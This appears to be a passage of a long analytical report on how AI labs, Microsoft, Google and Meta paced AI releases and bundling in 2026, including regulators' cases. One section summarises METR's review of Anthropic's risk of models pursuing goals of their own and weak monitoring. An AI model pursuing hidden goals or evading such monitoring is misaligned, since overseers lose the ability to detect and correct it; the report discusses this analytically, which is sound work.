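The two-week pause probably hurt OpenAI's chances much less than a six-month one would have. In Gan's model of the race, arriving two weeks late lowers a lab's chance of beating one equal rival from 50% to about 49%, while arriving six months late lowers it to 39%. A lab may lose little by pausing briefly, even in a close race, so OpenAI's willingness to take a short pause is little evidence of whether it would take a long one.

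OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level and that paying ChatGPT users were to get it over the following week. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presented this as a company releasing a model despite its own warning. But according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI limited the available version to defensive uses and would open the more advanced functions in stages, through a program for people who defend computer systems.

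The speed of the release doesn't show whether competition overrode OpenAI's decision. The company may have carried out the decision and built effective new safeguards, or it may have cut that work short because a rival was about to launch.

### Releases after the call for a slowdown

On September 12, nine days after Astra's launch, the heads of the leading labs backed a slower pace. By September 29, OpenAI had held back again, pulling the release of a new model over security worries, and GPT-6.1 looked likely to be late, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). The setback can't have lasted long, because on November 23 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper whose main ideas they credited to a still later version, 6.2 Astra.

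Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. They were faster and cheaper than the previous versions, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) notes that the launch came four days after METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

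New models kept coming out in the three months after the leaders backed a slower pace. This doesn't show that the leaders were insincere, since they had asked for a slowdown that would cover their rivals too, and a company may have finished most of the work on a model months before releasing it.

The companies were meanwhile competing over personal agents, AI systems that act for a user instead of only answering questions. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for customers on its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's Muse had a large head start among ordinary users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United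 States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

That is about one and a half million people a week. Each of them may connect an email account and a bank card, and teach the agent their habits. They would have to do this again to switch to another company's agent, so a company that waits may find it hard to win them back. In the model by Choi and colleagues, companies launch too early when being first is worth a lot, and it seems to be worth more for personal agents than for chatbots.

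OpenAI still took about three months to extend Dots to its cheaper plan. It may have been watching for accidents among a smaller group, or lacked the computing power to serve everyone at once. Ordinary pricing could also explain the delay, since companies often charge the keenest customers more for a new product before lowering the price. Releasing agents more widely is deployment rather than development, so it doesn't contradict a call for slower development.

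### Models and discoveries kept back

Labs regularly keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. On July 15, 2026, only Anthropic's own staff used its most capable model. Anthropic calls it Model 2 in its August risk report and rates it slightly above Mythos 5 overall. A company that keeps a model internal gives up sales and protects the public from misuse by outsiders. But it can still use the model to write code and do research, so the restriction may not slow development. Rivals can't see the model, so they can't easily check whether the company is keeping a promise to slow down.

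Anthropic has found a cheaper way to restrict a dangerous ability than withholding the whole model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Mythos lacks those safeguards, and only authorized organizations can use it (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). In April, the company let only a vetted group use the first Mythos. By November, it was selling a much newer Mythos-class model to the public and restricting only some of its uses.

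This arrangement costs little revenue, because security firms and medical researchers can apply for the full model. A rival could try to win the remaining customers by selling a version without safeguards, but many of them would be people no company wants to be seen supplying. Restraint that costs this little can survive competition, provided the safeguards hold up against people who try to get around them.

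Anthropic accepted greater harm to its business when it refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Those limits restrict how customers use a model, and keeping them didn't slow development.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They told the US government before the public, and withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027.

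The companies gave up scientific credit and striking publicity for their models by keeping their methods secret. A rival can't easily copy results it hasn't seen. But two companies found such weaknesses independently, so a third with a strong enough model could probably find them too, and it knows from the announcement that there is something to look for. Withholding the methods gives other people time to replace vulnerable systems. How much time they have depends on how quickly rival models improve, and the companies announced no pause in their own development.

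### METR's review of Anthropic

In most of these cases, the company that made the model also judged whether it was safe enough. Under its policy, Anthropic has outside reviewers assess some of its risk reports, and METR has done this several times. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, then updated the review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's public report. Outside review can therefore affect what a company publishes, though METR has no power to stop a release.

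METR's next review, on October 20, covered the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue goals of their own in important settings. In its August report, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low, while noting that the evidence could still support a rating of very low. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. It thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

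A more capable model would weaken that reason for reassurance. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

The review was also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, but METR's review appeared at least seven weeks after Anthropic published this report. The review covered the situation as of July 15, and Fable 5.2 came out less than three weeks after the review appeared. Anthropic can update its risk assessment for a single model between reports, but a full outside review of one generation of models may arrive just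 before the company releases the next.

### Competition or a change of mind?

Competitive pressure could explain Anthropic's weaker promise, but so could something the company learned about the risks. A company might find that a danger was smaller than it had feared, that its tests didn't work, or that no single company could provide the safeguards it had promised.

Anthropic's statements and risk ratings count against the idea that it came to see less danger. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its safety policy, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It had already lost confidence that it could show the biological risks were low, and six months after the rewrite it raised its rating of the risk from models with goals of their own. Its other reasons are better supported. In 2023 the company had promised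 to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, and it still had not defined most of the higher levels when it rewrote the policy. This supports its claim that the old policy was hard to carry out, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

Competition could still have been the deciding factor. A company with unreliable tests and no rivals could wait for better tests, which is roughly what Anthropic promised to do in 2023. Unreliable tests explain why Anthropic changed its thresholds, but not why it made its promise to delay depend on its competitors. It said it did so because pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. If that was its real reason, competition overrode an earlier commitment to slow down, though that commitment had not yet forced a long pause.

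Internal records would be the best evidence. Drafts and board minutes could show whether Anthropic's staff considered the old safeguards possible but too slow, and whether they raised the problem before or after a rival's launch. Release dates would also help if outsiders could compare them with the dates the company had planned. If a company repeatedly shortened its tests in the weeks after a competitor's announcement, it would be hard to attribute the change to new research.

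A company could also make its reasons for resuming easier to check by stating in advance what would end a pause. When OpenAI put its largest training run on hold in August, it said it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it didn't say how much would be enough. If it publishes a standard and resumes only after an outside evaluator confirms that the models meet it, new evidence would be the natural explanation. Competition would be the more likely cause if OpenAI resumes without publishing a standard, soon after a rival pulls ahead.

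## Why did Microsoft push Copilot on its customers, and what made it retreat?

AI companies can slow deployment by holding a product back, and users can slow it by refusing to use the product. Refusing is easy when the product is a separate app that nobody has to install, but harder when a company builds AI into software that people already rely on. Microsoft launched its AI assistant, Copilot, in 2023 and then added it to Windows, the operating system on most personal computers, and to Microsoft 365, a subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook.

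Microsoft later removed some Copilot buttons from Windows and apologized to its Australian subscribers. Neither step slowed AI development, but users who object to AI have few other ways to affect its deployment, so it matters how much their objections achieved.

### Defaults, bundles and repeated prompts

A platform owner (a company that controls software many people depend on) decides what users get by default. Some users keep the default because they like it, and others because changing it takes effort or they don't know they can.

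In a 2001 study of retirement savings, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea measured how strongly a default can affect people's choices. An American company had begun enrolling new employees in its savings plan unless they declined. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired shortly before the change, who had to sign up themselves. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the low savings rate and cautious fund the company had chosen. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found a fairly large effect on average, though in some studies the default had no effect or the opposite of the intended one.

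Defaults are weaker when people care about the choice and can easily change it. In 2024 an American judge found that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, handled about 80% of searches in Edge, the Microsoft browser where it is the default. Google handled most searches elsewhere. But the 80% covers only people who still used Edge, and many who prefer Google had already switched to Google's browser, Chrome.

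Even a weak default affects many people on a large platform. Microsoft designs Windows for over a billion users, according to its *Windows quality update* (2026), so a default that changes the behavior of 1% of them affects over 10 million people.

Bundling means offering a new feature only with a product people already use. Suppose a subscriber values Microsoft's apps at A$170 a year more than the best free substitute, counting the trouble of switching, and values Copilot at A$10 a year. The prices below are what Microsoft charged in Australia.

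| Choice | Value to the subscriber | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps without Copilot | A$170 | A$109 | A$61 |
| Apps with Copilot | A$180 | A$159 | A$21 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This subscriber would not pay A$50 for Copilot alone. They would accept the bundle if they thought the only alternative was to cancel, but would choose the apps without Copilot if they knew they could. Microsoft's income from them therefore depends on whether they find out about that plan.

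Part of the A$170 is a switching cost. A person who leaves has to move their files, learn new programs and cope with colleagues who still send Word documents. The harder it is to leave, the more a company can add to a product or charge for it before customers go. Leaving Windows can be even harder, because it may mean buying another computer or giving up programs that run only on Windows.

A company can also keep asking users to accept an AI feature. If a user has a 5% chance of accepting each time, the chance that they accept at least once in 20 prompts is 64%. One yes can be enough, and the company can ask again after every no. Some people will refuse every time, but the company loses little by asking them again unless it annoys them enough to leave.

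### Recall and the spread of Copilot buttons

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that regularly takes pictures of the screen so that users can later search for anything they have seen. It was meant for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computers with chips that run AI models on the machine. Security researchers warned that an attacker who got into such a computer could steal a detailed record of its owner's activity. Microsoft had planned to switch Recall on by default, but it announced that users would have to turn it on themselves, and then postponed the release. Windows Central's *You won* reports that the delay lasted a year while Microsoft dealt with major security and privacy flaws.

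Competition did not prevent this delay, even though Microsoft had presented Recall as a main attraction of its new computers. The critics had a big advantage because they could point to specific flaws that Microsoft could fix without cancelling the feature.

Copilot buttons were mostly a nuisance, so their critics had no comparable flaw to point to. Over the following year Microsoft added them to basic Windows apps, including the File Explorer file manager and the Notepad text editor. When it announced AI tools for Photos, Paint and the Snipping Tool, which takes screenshots, Microsoft said that as many as 75% of consumers were using AI "to have fun and be creative". That is weak evidence of demand for these features, because people who use AI for fun may not want it in a screenshot tool.

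Rob Helm, an analyst who has followed Microsoft for many years, gives a financial explanation in *Windows 11 To Get a 2026 AI Tax Break* (2026). He thinks an "AI tax" has forced every product group at the company to give up money, engineers and screen space to AI features, which the company often promotes with ads inside its apps. In his view, Microsoft believes these features help convince investors that its enormous spending on data centers and AI software can pay off.

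If Helm is right, capital led Microsoft to add AI to Windows whether or not users wanted it. This is an outside analyst's judgment, but it would explain why Microsoft added similar buttons to so many unrelated apps. Competition probably mattered too. Windows Central reported that Microsoft considered some of its less visible AI work important because makers of other operating systems were building similar tools for app developers.

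In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote on X that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", meaning an operating system in which AI agents carry out tasks for the user. Thousands replied, and Windows Central described the replies as overwhelmingly negative. According to ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows*, many asked why Microsoft was adding AI instead of making Windows faster and more reliable.

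Early in 2026, people familiar with Microsoft's plans told Windows Central that the company had paused work on new Copilot buttons for its basic apps and was reviewing the existing ones in Notepad and Paint. They also said Microsoft thought Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea instead of scrapping it.

### What Microsoft removed, and what it renamed

Davuluri made the retreat official on March 20, 2026, in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), a letter to the volunteers who test early versions of Windows. Davuluri promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points" (buttons or menu items that open Copilot), starting with the Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. Davuluri didn't define "unnecessary" in the letter, and Microsoft can remove an entry point without removing the AI behind it.

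By May 1, Microsoft had changed three of the four apps.

| App | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| Snipping Tool | Removed the "Ask Copilot" button |
| Photos | Removed the "Ask Copilot" button |
| Notepad | Replaced the Copilot icon with a "Writing Tools" label and kept the AI |
| Widgets | Announced quieter default settings, but no removal of Copilot |

The changes to Notepad and the Snipping Tool reached ordinary users as well as testers. Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11* (2026) reports that the Copilot button had disappeared from the Snipping Tool on PCs outside the testing program. In Notepad, the site found that the same AI had a new name but could still write text, rewrite it and change its tone.

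Microsoft also renamed the "AI features" section of Notepad's settings "Advanced features", according to Neowin's *Microsoft begins removing Copilot from Windows 11 apps* (2026). Users can opt out of the AI with a single switch in that section. The new label describes what the tool does more clearly, but it no longer mentions AI, so a person who wants no AI in Notepad has to guess where the switch is.

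Davuluri's July 31 report, Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), covered the first four months. Its one item about simplifying AI referred back to the changes announced in May and listed no new removals. Davuluri said many of the wider Windows improvements, which testers already had, would start reaching more PCs in the fall. Neither the March letter nor the July report mentioned Recall.

Later changes look less like concessions. In August Microsoft disabled "Ask Copilot" on the taskbar, a search box it was still testing with a small group, mostly business customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* reports that Microsoft called this temporary. The company mentioned user feedback, but it was also merging its consumer and business Copilot apps.

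In October, Microsoft was preparing to remove eight AI commands from File Explorer while keeping the functions themselves, according to Claessens's *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11* (2026). For files stored in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, a single "Ask Copilot" command replaced the separate ones (Topedia Blog, *"Ask Copilot" replaces Copilot actions in Windows File Explorer*, 2026). Users would see a less cluttered menu that still included Copilot.

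Microsoft reduced the number of places where Windows users saw Copilot while continuing to expand what its AI could do. *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the company said openly at a September event that it wanted to build AI more deeply into Windows. Later that month, *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) described the merged Copilot as the core of Microsoft's long-term AI strategy.

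### Anger, faulty updates or weak sales?

Microsoft presented the March letter as a response to feedback, and the timing fits. The pause on new buttons and the promise to remove old ones both came within about four months of the reaction to Davuluri's post. ITPro reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts the company was doing "foundational work to win back fans" of Windows and other products.

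Anger alone doesn't explain why Microsoft changed course when it did. Windows users had been complaining about AI since 2024, but the company had kept adding buttons. The replies to Davuluri were also a tiny, unrepresentative sample. Even 10,000 angry people would be only one in 100,000 Windows users.

Helm points to two other events at the start of 2026. One was a faulty Windows update that broke many PCs and that Microsoft had to recall twice. It strengthened the complaint that Microsoft was neglecting the basics, and it is the most natural explanation for the letter's many promises about reliability and updates. It explains the changes to Copilot less directly, because removing a button from Photos doesn't make updates safer. The connection would be that engineers who work on AI features have less time to fix Windows.

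The other event was the release of holiday sales data, which Helm thinks confirmed that AI features and Copilot+ PCs had not increased sales of Windows on new computers. Helm gives no figures, and total sales are a poor measure of demand for the AI features, because Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 10 in October 2025, which gave people another reason to buy a new computer. Still, Giret (2026) reports in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* that Microsoft and its partners later began dropping the "Copilot+ PC" name, and that Microsoft didn't use it to market its newest Surface computers. This suggests that the brand wasn't attracting customers.

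These explanations are compatible. Anger best explains what Microsoft chose to remove, since it cut some of the buttons people complained about and kept the less visible AI work. Weak sales would explain why it could remove them so easily. If a Copilot button in the Snipping Tool sold no computers, Microsoft lost little by giving it up. The faulty update made the complaints harder to ignore.

Investors' expectations did not prevent this retreat, but it was a weak test of their influence because Microsoft kept its AI strategy and its spending on data centers. A stronger test would be whether a company makes an AI feature easy to refuse when refusals would cost it money.

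### The cheaper plan that subscribers had to find

On October 31, 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 plans for individuals and families in Australia. It raised the price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. From January 2025, it also added Copilot and raised prices in other countries, though the increases differed.

Existing subscribers could keep their old features and price, without Copilot, by switching to a plan called Classic. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) says Microsoft didn't mention this in the blog post and two emails announcing the change. To find the Classic plan, subscribers had to open their account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. Those who did nothing moved to the more expensive plan when their subscriptions renewed.

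The ACCC sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*, Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung divide the claim into three alleged falsehoods: that subscribers had to accept Copilot, that they had to pay more, and that their only other option was to cancel. The regulator also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plans to keep more people on the expensive ones.

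ACCC chair Gina Cass-Gottlieb said that many people would not cancel lightly because Microsoft's apps were essential to them and had few substitutes. In the earlier example, this is the A$170 that keeps the subscriber from leaving. The regulator learned how to reach the Classic plans partly from customers' reports and Reddit discussions. So some customers did find the cheaper option, but they had to start canceling a subscription they wanted to keep.

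### An apology, then a defense

Microsoft apologized ten days after the ACCC filed its case. Microsoft (2025) wrote that it "could have been clearer" about the plan without AI, and that it had added the AI "in response to the demand for advanced AI tools". Subscribers who switched to Classic by December 31, 2025 could get a refund of the price difference from their first renewal after November 30, 2024. Some received a wrong link at first, according to CX Today's *Microsoft's refund glitch deepens customer trust challenge amid Australian legal action*.

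The apology finally told subscribers about the cheaper plan, but anyone who did nothing stayed on the plan with Copilot and received no refund. Moving everybody to Classic would have taken Copilot away from some subscribers who were using it, but Microsoft could have asked every subscriber to choose, or moved only those who had never opened Copilot.

*Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, reports that in court Microsoft admits raising the prices and does not dispute that the blog post and emails left out the Classic plans. Microsoft argues that software subscribers expect the product to change, and that "delivering the latest innovations" is the essence of what they pay for. On this view, Copilot was the next improvement to the software, not a separate product that needed subscribers' consent.

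Microsoft also describes Classic as a "retention offer", a temporary deal for people who are about to leave. Companies often make such offers only to customers who start to cancel, because offering everyone a discount would defeat the purpose. But Classic let subscribers keep the product they already had at the price they were already paying, which isn't a discount in the usual sense. Microsoft replies that Classic was a lesser product because it would not receive further AI-related updates.

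Microsoft points out that its emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that a support article and another blog post in January 2025 mentioned Classic. Many affected subscribers had yet to renew by then, so the information could have helped them if they had seen it. Maddocks doubts this will be enough, because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message gives an ordinary customer. Microsoft also mentions a switch for disabling Copilot, available from January 2025. Subscribers who used it could avoid the AI, but would still pay the higher price unless they changed plans.

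Maddocks thinks Microsoft will struggle to win. When the firm published its analysis in July 2026, Microsoft had recently filed its defense and the Federal Court had not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

### What the default could be worth

Suppose all 2.7 million subscribers faced an increase of A$50 a year. This is a simplification, because the Family plan rose by A$40 and some people paid monthly. If 90% stayed on the more expensive plan by default, Microsoft would collect an extra A$121.5 million a year. If it instead asked everyone to choose, and 30% chose the plan with Copilot, it would collect an extra A$40.5 million. The default would bring in A$81 million more a year without making Copilot more useful to anyone.

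Both percentages are invented, but a weaker default effect would still be valuable. With the participation rates that Madrian and Shea found, 86% under automatic enrollment and 49% without it, the difference would be about A$50 million. Retirement savings are a rough guide at best, because most employees gain from saving, while many subscribers may have had no use for Copilot and so would have had more reason to look for a way out.

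In Australia, the maximum penalty for each breach of the law against misleading customers is A$50 million or three times the benefit to the company, whichever is greater. (If a court can't determine the benefit, the second figure becomes 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.) On a benefit of A$81 million, the maximum would be A$243 million. A company that cared only about money would risk that penalty if it thought the chance of having to pay was less than one in three. Compensation for customers and damage to its reputation would make the risk less attractive, but a penalty below the maximum would make it more attractive.

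Bundling Copilot can pay for only a small part of the cost of building AI. If 90 million subscribers worldwide each paid an extra US$30 a year, Microsoft would collect US$2.7 billion, about a third of 1% of the $795 billion that banks expect Microsoft and four other large companies to invest in 2026. The extra revenue may matter more as a sign of demand, because it looks the same whether subscribers wanted Copilot or never noticed that they could refuse it. An investor who took all of it as evidence that people want AI would overestimate the returns on building more.

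### What regulators can change

Authorities in other countries have taken up similar complaints. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, opened an investigation on June 26, 2026. Its *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into the "Microsoft 365" subscription* (2026) describes a concern that Microsoft put customers on a more expensive plan unless they withdrew. The authority thinks this may be an aggressive practice, one that unduly restricts customers' freedom to choose, and that Microsoft may also have failed to inform them. Microsoft said it would cooperate, according to Segreti's *Italy regulator probes Microsoft over Microsoft 365 price hike*.

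Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation on July 27 and announced it two days later. A yearly Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026). The CMA will examine whether customers received clear information about their options and the difference in cost before they renewed, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). It has not found that Microsoft broke the law and plans its next update by the end of 2026.

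Customers get more protection in some countries than in others. When Consumer NZ, a consumer organization, complained about the same practice, New Zealand's Commerce Commission chose not to investigate.

None of these authorities is trying to slow AI. The CMA said it supported AI adoption across the country but that customers needed clear and timely information, according to Reuters' *UK regulator investigates whether Microsoft misled personal and family customers*. A company can meet that demand by describing the cheaper plan in its emails while keeping the Copilot plan as the default. Some customers would then switch, but those who ignored the email would still pay for Copilot.

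A separate investigation by Britain's CMA could go further. The CMA is examining Microsoft's business software, including whether bundling and default settings limit customers' choices, and must decide by February 2027 whether to give the company "strategic market status". That status would let the CMA set rules for Microsoft's conduct, not only for what it tells customers.

Even honest emails may help home subscribers only for a while. In its defense in Australia, Microsoft describes the Classic plans as temporary. Once it withdraws them, subscribers will have no plan that offers the same apps without charging for Copilot.

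## Can people refuse AI in Google Search and WhatsApp?

Microsoft's subscribers could avoid paying for Copilot by finding a cheaper plan or canceling. Google Search and WhatsApp are free, so people who don't want AI in them can only switch it off, work around it or leave. Competition authorities in Britain, Italy and the European Union have all ordered changes to how these products handle AI, but mainly to protect websites and rival AI companies.

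### What a searcher can turn off

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary, drawn from web pages, that Google places above the ordinary search results. AI Mode is a separate view of Google Search that gives longer answers and takes follow-up questions, like a chatbot. Google began showing AI Overviews to American users in May 2024 and opened AI Mode to all of them a year later. People generally choose to open AI Mode, but Google decides which searches get an AI Overview.

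Google has treated AI Overviews as a built-in part of search, with no setting to turn them off. Searchers can select the "Web" filter, which shows only links, but they have to select it again for each new search. Technically confident users can set their browser to go straight to the filtered page, or install an extension that hides the summaries. These workarounds can fail when Google changes its pages.

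Avoiding AI Mode may also become harder. Google told the CMA, the British competition regulator, that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as one experience, in which people move from a summary to a conversation without starting again.

Google says that AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly active users and AI Mode more than a billion, according to TechSpot. The first number can't measure consent, because people see AI Overviews without having to agree to them. If Google counts everyone who is shown a summary, someone who scrolls past 20 summaries a month counts as much as someone who reads all 20. The AI Mode figure is better evidence of interest, but one visit a month out of curiosity could count as active use. A better measure would be how many people kept the summaries if Google asked them to choose.

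### How many clicks do the summaries take?

AI Overviews also affect the websites they draw on, because people who have read the answer have less reason to visit the source. Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 consenting American adults and examined nearly 69,000 Google searches from March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one, according to 陳 (2026), in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*. They clicked a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time.

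At those rates, 1,000 searches without summaries produce 150 clicks, while 1,000 with summaries produce 90 (80 on ordinary results and 10 on cited sources), a drop of 40%. The effect on all search traffic depends on how often Google shows a summary. Pew found one in about 18% of searches, which would reduce total clicks by roughly 7% if the other searches were unaffected. If Google showed summaries in half of all searches, the reduction would be 20%.

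Pew recorded what people did, which is more reliable than asking them to remember. But Google doesn't add summaries to searches at random. It adds them more often to questions, and a person who only wants a quick fact might not have clicked anything even without a summary. Some of the difference between 8% and 15% probably comes from the kinds of searches that get summaries. Google called the study's method flawed and its searches unrepresentative. The company could settle much of the argument by hiding summaries from a random group of users and publishing the effect on clicks.

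### Why one website gains little by refusing

Google collects web pages with a program called a crawler. Until 2026, a publisher that let the crawler copy its pages for ordinary search also supplied material for AI Overviews. (The CMA uses "publisher" for anyone who puts content on the web, including shops and travel sites.) A setting called Google-Extended let publishers keep their pages out of Google's separate Gemini products, but it didn't apply to AI Overviews. To stay out of AI Overviews, a publisher had to either leave Google Search or forbid Google from showing any preview of its text, which made its ordinary search results less attractive.

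Even a publisher that is free to choose has to consider its competitors. Suppose two sites answer the same question, and Google can write a summary if at least one allows it. The table applies Pew's click rates to 1,000 searches and assumes the sites split ordinary clicks equally.

| | B allows AI use | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A allows AI use** | 45 clicks each | A gets 50, B gets 40 |
| **A refuses** | A gets 40, B gets 50 | 75 clicks each |

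If only one site refuses, it loses the few clicks it got from the summary, and the summary still takes most of the visits it took before. If both refuse, the summary disappears and both gain. Each site should therefore refuse if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-six chance of refusing. The sites are in a similar position to the two companies in the race that would each slow down if they trusted the other to do so. On the real web, thousands of sites may answer the same question, and one willing site can be enough for a summary. Publishers who agreed to refuse together might also break competition law, as might AI companies that agreed to pause.

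### What Britain lets publishers refuse

In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, the same status it is considering for Microsoft's business software. That status let the CMA impose the publisher rule on June 3, 2026. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) lets publishers refuse the use of their content for grounding, which means looking up pages while answering a question and basing the answer on them. Publishers can also refuse its use for training models, including fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a particular task. The rule covers AI in search and separate products such as Gemini. Google doesn't have to remove content it used to train models before the publisher refused.

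Google is not allowed to punish a publisher for refusing by ranking its site lower or displaying it differently in ordinary results. The rule covers answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Google could still retaliate in other countries, so the CMA added a provision against that.

Google had six months, until December 3, to comply with most of the rule. It has until March 3, 2027 to let publishers refuse grounding page by page, so a newspaper could, for example, withhold its investigations but allow its recipes. Google must also credit sources clearly in AI answers and tell publishers how often people see and click their content there.

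Before the decision, Google argued that page-by-page controls would require constant crawling and make search results inconsistent. It also warned that if publishers could make separate choices about grounding and training outside search, they could free-ride by keeping the traffic from AI answers while withholding the material that makes the AI possible. Finally, it said parts of the rule might restrict it more than its AI rivals.

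The CMA kept the page-by-page controls because it had seen no evidence that they would increase crawling. But it didn't require separate choices about grounding and training outside search, or separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Many publishers had wanted Google to use different crawlers for search and AI, which the CMA considered less proportionate than good controls and no more effective. Some had wanted Google to ask permission first. Under the final rule, Google can use a site's content until its owner objects. Even after a publisher refuses, Google can still get its content from open-source datasets, a gap many publishers had warned about.

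Google tested an AI search opt-out with some British websites in Search Console, its tool for site owners, and said that using it would not affect ordinary search rankings. The company planned to extend the opt-out worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*) and did so on August 31. The British regulator's rule covered only answers shown in Britain, but it led Google to offer the choice to publishers everywhere.

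### Few publishers have tried it

In the fall, publishers were still hesitating to test Google's AI opt-out. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). Google had told publishers how often their content appeared in AI features but not how many clicks it brought them. British publishers were due to get the click data by December 3. Dicker expected it shortly before Black Friday, when publishers might be reluctant to change anything that affected their traffic. The Economist's head of generative AI said the magazine's group had not tested the opt-out either.

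Google has also given publishers more to lose by refusing. By July it was putting its Top Stories carousels, rows of links to news articles, inside AI Overviews (Southern, 2026, *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*). It has been paying about 100 publishers based on how much their content contributes to AI answers (The Information, *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*). It has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they refuse AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*).

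The ban on retaliation may not help with the last of these. The ban protects a publisher's place in ordinary results, but Google can argue that it has no reason to pay for content it isn't allowed to use. Losing that payment could hurt a struggling newspaper as much as a lower ranking would.

The rule could be working even if few publishers use the control, because the CMA also wanted to improve their bargaining position. A publisher that gets a better deal by threatening to use the control has benefited without using it. Payments to publishers would be better evidence of success than refusals, if outsiders could tell which payments Google would have made anyway. The CMA has said it may take further measures to ensure publishers get fair value.

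Searchers still have no setting that turns off AI Overviews. If many publishers refused to let Google use their pages in them, Google would have less to summarize and might show fewer or worse AI Overviews, but a searcher who dislikes them can't make publishers refuse.

The CMA's next proposal would give searchers a more direct choice. On September 23, it published plans for a screen in Google's Chrome browser, on desktop computers and iPhones, that would require people to pick a search service from up to 12 options. They could try their choice for at least a week, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*. Some people could pick a search engine with less AI, but the list would also be open to AI assistants, so others might replace their search engine with a chatbot. The CMA was still considering responses in early November, according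 to Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp

Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. It appeared as a round button on the main screen and in the search bar. When the BBC asked about complaints that April, WhatsApp called the assistant "entirely optional", but users could not remove it or its button. They could ignore it, delete any conversation with it, or use a privacy setting that stops people in a particular chat from using Meta AI on that chat's messages.

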